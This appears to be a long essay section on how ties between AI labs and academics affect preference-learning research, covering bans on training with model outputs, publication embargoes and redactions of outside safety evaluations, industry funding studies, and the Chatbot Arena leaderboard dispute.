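Even after a lab approves a paper, who owns the code affects when it can be released. A university group that owns its code can release it the same day, whereas an intern needs a second permission from the lab. The DAPO team at ByteDance and Tsinghua got both permissions and published its training code and problems with the paper.

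### Bans on training with a lab's outputs

OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and other closed labs have similar clauses. Labs include these clauses because a rival that trains on a chatbot's answers gets much of the benefit of the developer's preference data without paying annotators.

In preference learning, OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models can affect the method itself, because a model's judgment that one answer is better than another is also an output. An academic can safely use GPT-5 to compare two finished models. If the academic then uses the same judgments to train a reward model, or to train a chatbot with DPO, the work starts to look like model development. It is unclear whether a doctoral student's seven-billion-parameter chatbot competes with ChatGPT, and few students would want to risk a legal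 dispute to find out.

The Early Access Terms were stricter because they forbade researchers to train any model on the outputs. A safety researcher could have used o3-mini to judge 10,000 pairs of answers and published how often its verdicts matched people's. But they couldn't have trained a small reward model on those verdicts to see which of o3-mini's mistakes the small model learned.

Researchers can still write about their results under such a ban, but it may stop them from releasing the trained model. It can also slow adoption of a method. A lab's lawyers may not want engineers to use a dataset full of a competitor's outputs, so someone has to retest the method on other data first.

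Labs can relax these bans without giving up all control. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. Starting with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta allowed this use, subject to the naming rule that Tülu 3 followed.

### Confidential guidelines and human data

Labs give annotators guidelines on what counts as a better answer, and often keep those guidelines confidential. Without them, a published result can be impossible to repeat, even if the paper describes the algorithm fully.

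Suppose a lab tells its annotators to prefer the shorter of two correct answers. When the longer answer is slightly more complete, they still choose the short one 80% of the time. A university team then repeats the experiment without knowing about this instruction, and its annotators choose the short answer only 40% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between the short answer and the long one is the logarithm of the odds:

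lab: log(0.80 / 0.20) = +1.39

university: log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

Both teams used the same algorithm, but the lab's model would learn to be brief and the university's would learn to be wordy. If the lab had reported that its method stopped models from being wordy, the university team would conclude that the method didn't work.

A lab could prevent this by publishing the guidelines without the labels. OpenAI partly did this in 2022 by printing excerpts from its annotators' instructions in the InstructGPT paper.

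The labels are harder to release because vendors often forbid it and labs guard their data from competitors. Data from real users also raise privacy problems, since people tell chatbots about their health, families and jobs. OpenAI tells applicants to the Economic Research Exchange that it will not share conversation data under any circumstances. The rule is sensible, but it stops academics from checking a lab's claim that users preferred one model's answers to another's.

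### A result outsiders cannot repeat

Confidentiality makes part of Wen and colleagues' work on training without human labels hard to reproduce. An outside group could repeat most of their tests on Llama, but the Claude experiment relied on an unreleased pretrained model, production-quality human labels and an internal reward model as the judge.

Outsiders have none of these. They can't use the Claude model that Anthropic sells instead, because the method depends on the probabilities a pretrained model gives to each label, and the Claude model has already been post-trained.

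A university group could try the experiment with an open model, public human labels and a different judge. If the assistant trained on human labels then won clearly, the open model might have been too weak to label well, the public labels might have been better than Anthropic's, or Anthropic's judge might have favoured the assistant trained without human labels. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

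Anthropic could let a visiting academic rerun the comparison with a judge the academic chooses and publish the scores. That would solve the problem, which a longer paper would not, and Anthropic would not have to release anything itself.

### Tighter and looser rules since 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI would have to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some researchers also said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weaker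 or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).

Six months is a long time to delay a paper in preference learning. The papers on RLOO and GRPO came out in the same month, and two groups were ready to publish inoculation prompting at about the same time. If one of those two groups had been under a six-month embargo, the other would have got the credit. An embargo would be especially hard on interns, who may leave after three months and then have to apply for jobs without being able to show their best work.

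OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a Wired article in which four people said the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's negative effects. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees left over the issue, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had already said publicly when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

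The accounts of DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI's reluctance both rely on anonymous sources, who may have been unhappy for other reasons. But OpenAI's economic research team also launched the Economic Research Exchange, so outside economists have good reason to ask for a written limit on its review.

At least one restriction has loosened. In November 2026, DeepMind employees were challenging contract clauses that banned them for life from criticising the company. Google said that it had removed the ban from new hires' contracts and didn't apply it to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, but the older contracts were still in dispute. Although the clauses concern speech in general rather than research papers, a professor who takes leave to work at a lab may later want to criticise its methods in a lecture, and so has reason to check for such a clause before signing.

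### The dispute over outside evaluators

Labs have argued about publication rights most openly with the outside organisations that assess their models' safety. These evaluators don't usually study preference learning, but some now work inside labs with about the same access as embedded researchers, so their publication terms suggest what academics could ask for.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators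 at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Such a ban would be awkward for a university department, whose students often intern at several companies.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large.

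METR's first assessment under Anthropic's new access arrangement came out in November 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The assessment included a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

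Disclosing cuts to a paper is much better than making them silently, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. But a method paper also needs enough detail for others to use the method. If a lab removed most of the training details from a paper on a new preference algorithm, a note about the cuts wouldn't help anyone use the algorithm.

### Delay and secrecy in the life sciences

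The best-known evidence on how industry ties affect publication comes from medicine and biology. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed faculty at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. Of the 2,167 who replied (a 64% response rate), 19.8% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results.

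Delays were more common among faculty with industry research ties and among those commercialising their own work. That doesn't prove companies caused the delays, since they may choose academics whose discoveries can be patented. The survey also relied on people to admit to behaviour many scientists disapprove of, so the true rate of delay may be higher.

For *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked administrators at 122 American medical schools which contract clauses they would accept from a company paying for a drug trial, and 107 took part. More than 85% would refuse to let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But 41% would let the sponsor forbid researchers to share the data with third parties after the trial, while 34% would refuse and the rest weren't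 sure. The schools protected the right to publish a paper much more firmly than the right to share the data behind it. The Claude experiment shows the same weakness in preference learning.

The survey percentages don't apply to AI, partly because the surveys are old. Drug companies also often delay publication only until they have filed a patent application, after which publication does them much less harm. A lab that protects a training recipe as a trade secret has a reason to delay indefinitely, because the recipe loses its value once it is published. Medical schools also negotiate as institutions and employ contract specialists, whereas an intern usually signs alone and probably wants the job too much to dispute a publication clause.

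### Reasons for review and less costly terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Labs also have to protect users' privacy and comply with the law. These are good reasons for a lab to review some papers before publication, but most of them don't require the lab to have a veto.

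A paper may reveal a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. The lab needs time to fix the problem, so the two sides can agree to withhold the prompt until a set date. To protect privacy, a lab can check a dataset before the researcher receives it and allow only aggregated figures to leave its systems. The review of the finished paper can then be short.

Trade secrets are harder to handle. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks. The same problem arises in preference learning, where the findings are often about the training method itself. An academic can't explain why a reward model favours flattery without describing how the lab trained it. The least bad solution is for the lab to list what must stay secret before the project starts, so that the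 academic can decline the project if nothing publishable would remain.

A fixed review period prevents a lab from blocking a paper by never replying. University contracts with companies in other fields commonly allow 30 to 60 days. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the companies in an earlier study a draft of its public report one week before publication, to notify them rather than to ask for approval. The companies' comments led only to minor edits. Some material had already been redacted by then, so a week might be too short for a lab seeing the material for the first time.

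For most academic projects, a reasonable clause would give the lab 30 days to request the removal of items on the agreed list. The researchers could publish if the lab didn't reply, and could disclose any cuts it had made. A student would have to finish a draft a month before a conference deadline, which is inconvenient but much better than a six-month embargo.

Good publication clauses don't remove every pressure on researchers. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it fought redactions, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims. An academic who hopes for another year of access may also hold back, even if no clause requires it.

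The University of California, Berkeley, made openness the default for a group of companies through the Open Research Commons at BAIR, its AI research lab. The Commons started in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing, and Clarifai, an AI software company, joined later. Facebook AI (2019) announced that the partners expected to publish all the research and open-source the code. Facebook planned up to eight projects a year for five years, each pairing a graduate student and a professor with a Facebook researcher. A Facebook committee identified the projects, so the company still had a strong influence on what the students studied.

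That is a partner's description of the agreement, and "expected" is weaker than "guaranteed". The Commons also began before ChatGPT made training recipes so valuable. Companies may find it much harder to promise openness for the methods behind their main products than for work on robotics or computer vision.

Academics will need help to get such terms. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematicians who work with companies often have less bargaining power and less access to legal advice. It calls on academic organisations to provide lawyers and help develop codes of practice, and on companies to let collaborators speak openly about corporate policies. A computer science department could start by negotiating one standard internship agreement with each lab, so that students don't have to bargain over publication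 themselves.

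## Does support from labs change what academics study and conclude?

An academic who is free to publish everything may still do different research because of a lab's support. That support clearly affects which questions academics study, since labs often list the topics they will fund. There is much less evidence that it affects what academics in AI conclude. Most of the evidence that company support affects conclusions comes from medicine, tobacco and social media, where companies had profitable products to defend.

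Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues collect much of this evidence in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). They chose their examples to argue for stronger safeguards, so the review is better at explaining how companies influence research than at showing how often they do.

### Questions, designs, reports and jobs

A lab can influence which questions researchers study just by funding some and not others. For example, OpenAI named the topics for its Superalignment grants, and Anthropic's fellows choose from their mentors' ideas. But nobody knows what the recipients would have studied otherwise.

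A company can also shift a field without changing any researcher's mind, by funding researchers whose methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Suppose 50 researchers test preference-learning methods with AI judges, another 50 test them with real users, and each publishes one paper a year. If labs support 20 of the first group, and each of those 20 then publishes three papers a year, the share of papers using AI judges rises from 50% to 64%. Similarly, in cardiology, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field.

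A shortage of money also narrows what academics study. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most worked in academia. The main obstacles to studying people directly were a lack of time, funding and participants, and many respondents also described tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. Bo and colleagues point out that RLHF uses people as a source of training signals without making them the subject of the research. An academic who can't afford participants may therefore study the algorithm instead, even if no lab has suggested it.

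The second route is study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards in different studies of Facebook. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) Academics working with Meta on possible harms to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, but correcting for the many outcomes they had tested raised this to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but even the corrected result would have been significant under the looser standard.

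No one seems to have documented a lab pushing an academic towards a biased design in preference learning, but it would be easy to do. A researcher could tune a favoured method carefully and run its rival once. Even if the two methods were equally good, the best of 20 runs of one would beat a single run of the other by about 2.3 points on average, given the noise that Olmo 3's developers measured on AlpacaEval (a standard deviation of 1.24 points). This bias can also arise without lab money, because academics want the methods they invented to win.

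Companies can also influence what researchers report. The evidence in AI is mostly about labs' own employees, and includes the accounts of delayed papers at Google DeepMind and unwelcome economic findings at OpenAI. The best-known case is Timnit Gebru's. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. There doesn't seem to be a comparable public case of an academic suppressing a preference-learning result to please a funder, although successful suppression would be hard to find.

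The fourth route, the hope of being hired, has the least direct evidence. Most new AI PhDs in North America go into industry, and over a third of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, so many young researchers have a reason to avoid annoying labs. But criticism can also impress an employer. OpenAI hired one of the Stanford students whose DPO paper had challenged PPO, an OpenAI algorithm. Researchers could check whether students who later join a lab had criticised it less than other students. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the students had held back or the lab had hired people who already agreed with it.

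### Papers with company funding

The largest study of company funding in AI, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covers citations rather than conclusions. Gnewuch and Ruas analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with the main comparisons covering 2018 to 2022. They took funders' names from the acknowledgements recorded in Scopus, a database of publications, then checked the more common names by hand and matched the rest with software. They counted a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit, so the category is broader than the "Big Tech" in the title.

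Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge support, and free computing or model access may not appear as funding. The data also end just as ChatGPT was making RLHF famous, so they exclude most research on preference learning for chatbots.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Mean age of cited papers |
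|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers clearly receive more citations, but Gnewuch and Ruas's headline figures exaggerate the difference. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation makes large groups look worse.

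A rough model shows how much this matters. If doubling the required number of citations halves the number of papers that reach it, the h-index grows with the square root of the number of papers. If companies had funded as many papers as public and non-profit bodies did, with the same pattern of citations, they would have had 5.2 times as many papers but an h-index only 2.3 times as high. The 12% would have dropped to about 5%, close to the 4% for the other funders. The medians don't have this problem, and they still differ by a factor of two.

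Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. They interpret this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

The paper's evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker than its title suggests. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even stronger bias towards papers with their own funding status. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers.

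The preference for recent work is also small. On average, company-funded research cited papers about three months newer than those cited by unfunded research, and less than two months newer than those cited by publicly funded research. A fast-changing field could easily produce a gap of this size.

Higher citation rates don't show that company-funded papers are biased or better. Companies may choose researchers who are already well known. They also pay for tools that other researchers have to cite, such as PyTorch, the machine-learning software created at Meta. Citation counts also include citations from critics who think a paper is wrong.

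To detect bias, researchers would have to compare conclusions about the same question. They could collect every published comparison of DPO and PPO, record who paid for each, and check whether the funder's preferred method won more often. Nobody appears to have done this for preference learning, but medical researchers have done similar work on drugs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that studies funded by manufacturers routinely find greater effectiveness.

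The comparison with drug trials may not apply well to training methods. A drug company loses sales if a trial goes badly, but OpenAI doesn't earn royalties from PPO and can switch to DPO for free. Labs have a much stronger interest in the results of studies that rank their products.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks language models by human preference. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

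The project turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties. A 17-point lead means winning about 52%.

The Berkeley team depended on labs' cooperation because it could rank a closed model only while the developer served it through an API. The team's early sponsors included Kaggle, a data-science company that Google owns. Labs benefited by receiving prompts from real users. A lab that served its own model could keep every prompt sent to it. If a third party hosted the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data involving it.

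In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. They studied about two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, and also collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models. The Arena's team, by then operating as LMArena, disputed several findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. These were the main disagreements:

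| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, Google tested ten, and academic labs tested none | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test models if there was capacity |
| Data | Closed models received 61.4% of the data, with 20.4% going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google | Open models made up 40.9% of the Arena's activity |
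| Benefit of many tests | About 50 points for 20 versions in a simulation | About 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| One model entered twice | Scores of 1,069 and 1,052 | The difference is within normal error |
| Training on Arena data | Win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena |

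The two sides' figures are closer than they appear. Singh and colleagues put models with downloadable weights at 29.7% and fully open-source models at 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%, compared with LMArena's 40.9%. LMArena was objecting to a comparison that used only the fully open-source models.

The argument about private testing is harder to settle because choosing the best of many versions has two effects, the first of which is statistical. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, and one scored 17 points higher than the other. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11, so LMArena was right that the gap was within normal error.

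But a developer can exploit random error by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. If the error has a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 22 points too high on average, even if all 27 versions were identical. More votes reduce the error. Votes cast after release also reduce the bias, because the developer had not seen them when choosing which score to publish. If half the votes behind a published score came after release, about half the bias would remain.

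This supports LMArena's claim that the effect fades. The larger figures in Singh and colleagues' paper depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had to assume. One passage gives a gain of 100 points for 10 versions, but another gives 50 points for 20.

The second effect doesn't fade, because versions of a model really do differ and private testing lets a developer find the one that Arena visitors like best. In Singh and colleagues' other experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, a gap that is probably too large to be only noise. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find their best model this way. The software developer Simon Willison replied that the policy gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

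Willison's objection is stronger if visitors' votes are a poor guide to quality. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the high Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download later ranked much lower. Reward models can also be a poor guide to quality.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often the Arena showed each model. On its busiest day, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. They counted 205 models that the Arena had effectively stopped showing without announcing it, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. Nearly two-thirds of the 205 had open weights or were fully open source.

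LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often because this makes the site more pleasant to use. That is a sensible reason, but the practice also sends the most data to companies that already lead the ranking. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large developers. Academics running a ranking can favour big labs without intending to, because the site needs popular models to attract visitors.

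The critics had interests of their own, since most of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw Cohere's Aya Expanse model. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private tests on the main ranking were part of their experiment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also had co-authors from Princeton, Stanford and other universities, and it later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

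LMArena promised to say explicitly that every developer could test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. These changes deal fairly well with the statistical error, but they don't include the critics' most important proposal, to publish the score of every version tested.

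### From university project to company

The Arena's dependence on labs later became commercial. When its team formed a company, LMArena, in spring 2025, they had not decided how to make money, but they expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. In May, LMArena announced $100 million from investors, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. It promised never to compromise good science for commercial goals.

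LMArena introduced a paid evaluation service for labs and other businesses that September (LMArena, *New Product*). By June 2026, the company was earning at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). The University of California also co-led its second investment round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). In October, the company, now called Arena, raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

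Arena now sells services to companies whose products it ranks. This creates the same conflict of interest that bond-rating agencies have when they are paid by the borrowers they rate. There is no public evidence that Arena has raised a customer's score, and doing so would damage the reputation that makes its service valuable. A subtler risk is that it will avoid rules its biggest customers dislike, such as a requirement that every private test be published. The University of California also has a financial interest in the company's success, so Berkeley academics who study the ranking should disclose that interest.

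The paid service also ties the ranking more closely to model training. LMArena explained in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* that labs need feedback on how to improve their models. The project began by giving academics a rare source of fresh human preferences, but it now has far more data than it shares with them. In the same announcement, LMArena reported 50 million votes in a matter of months and 145,000 openly released comparisons, equivalent to about 0.3% of the votes. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes in total.

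### Testing the safeguards

Having an independent body choose the projects is the best protection against a lab steering research towards convenient questions. In the Alignment Project, for example, OpenAI contributes money but the UK government selects the recipients. Even with independent selection, a researcher who will later need the lab's data or want a job there still has a reason to please it. Independent selection also has little effect if the fund's overall topic excludes questions the lab would find awkward.

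Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge a study more cautiously, but researchers often leave things out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships, but only 472 independent academic papers in OpenAlex, a publication database, that acknowledged Meta. The comparison is rough because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found researchers who disclosed company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests.

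Even complete disclosure may not tell readers much if nearly everyone has ties. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. For preference learning, it would help if authors also listed free credits, early access to models and any current job negotiations with a lab whose work they assess, although a student can't usefully disclose a vague hope of being hired one day.

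Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. It would suit comparisons of training methods, because researchers could commit in advance to the number of settings they will try for each method, the judge's instructions and the test prompts. This would prevent them from comparing a method's best run out of 20 with a rival's only run. Preregistration would be less useful while someone is still inventing a method, because plans change every week. It also can't reveal whether a company examined the data first and offered the academics only the questions with reassuring answers.

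Having several funders reduces the power of each one. The PRISM project received help from competing labs, so no single company could have ended it by withdrawing credits. But labs also share interests. The Arena worked with all the major developers, and critics said that large companies as a group did better than small companies and universities. Adding another large lab as a sponsor would not have fixed that, so at least one important funder needs to be outside the industry.

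An outside observer can report on what happens inside a collaboration. The most thorough test of this was a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which Meta and a team of academics measured how the platforms affected voters' attitudes. They preregistered their analyses, and Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the independent observer. He concluded that the research was rigorous but that the arrangement was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission".

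Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain what that permission involved. The two academic leaders already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project. Meta also had to approve every experimental design. The academics could therefore do honest work on each question, but Meta controlled which questions they could ask.

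The observer and the preregistered plans also failed to reveal an important problem. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content that reduced how much of it people saw. One of the main experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with one in date order and found no measurable effect on political polarisation. If the measures had made the usual feed less harmful than normal, this result might not apply to ordinary times. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the researchers had not disclosed the measures when they published, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account.

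A study of chatbot users could easily have the same problem. Suppose academics measure which of two training methods produces answers that users prefer, and the lab changes both models' instructions halfway through the study. The academics might attribute the change in users' preferences to the training. A good agreement would require the lab to keep a dated log of every change to the models and the product, and to let the observer inspect it. An observer who relies on what the company chooses to mention can do little more than describe the limits of the arrangement, although Wagner's description was valuable.

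These safeguards also can't ensure that the data are complete. In Meta's earlier data-sharing project, Social Science One, academics waited almost two years for data. They had written several papers before learning that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users it should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had omitted them deliberately. But outsiders had no second source to check the data against, which would also be true of a lab's private preference data.

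### The cost of keeping away

Avoiding labs altogether would protect academics from some of these pressures, but it would often make their research worse. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation. They accept that collaborations give academics data they could not otherwise get and help companies use academic findings.

An academic without ties to labs may spend years on a problem that labs no longer care about. A doctoral student who began in early 2023 to design a value function for PPO that needed less compute would have seen both Cohere and DeepSeek publish methods without a value function by February 2024. An intern at either company would have found this out sooner. The student's work might still have been useful, since ByteDance later brought the value function back. Outsiders can also miss problems that appear only at large scale, such as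 GRPO's instability in very large models.

Academic criticism is also weaker without access to a lab's current models. A lab can easily dismiss a flaw found in a small model from 2023 by replying that its current models are different. Even if the flaw remains, the academics can't show it.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" illustrates what outsiders can miss. Singh and colleagues learned about private testing because Cohere had entered its own models and asked the organisers why those models appeared so seldom. They then used Cohere's models to measure the benefit of entering several versions. An academic group with no lab connection could have analysed the public data, but would probably not have known about the private tests. The critics' industry ties gave them useful knowledge and a reason to attack their rivals' advantages.

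How much independence academics need from labs depends on what they are studying. Researchers comparing DPO with GRPO can work with a lab at fairly low risk, because the lab can use whichever method works better and other groups can repeat the test if the team releases its code and data. Ranking the labs' products requires more independence, since a good result can be worth a lot to a company and outsiders may never see the underlying votes. Researchers who do this may still have to rely on the labs for access, but they should get salaries and running costs elsewhere and publish the scores of every model they test.
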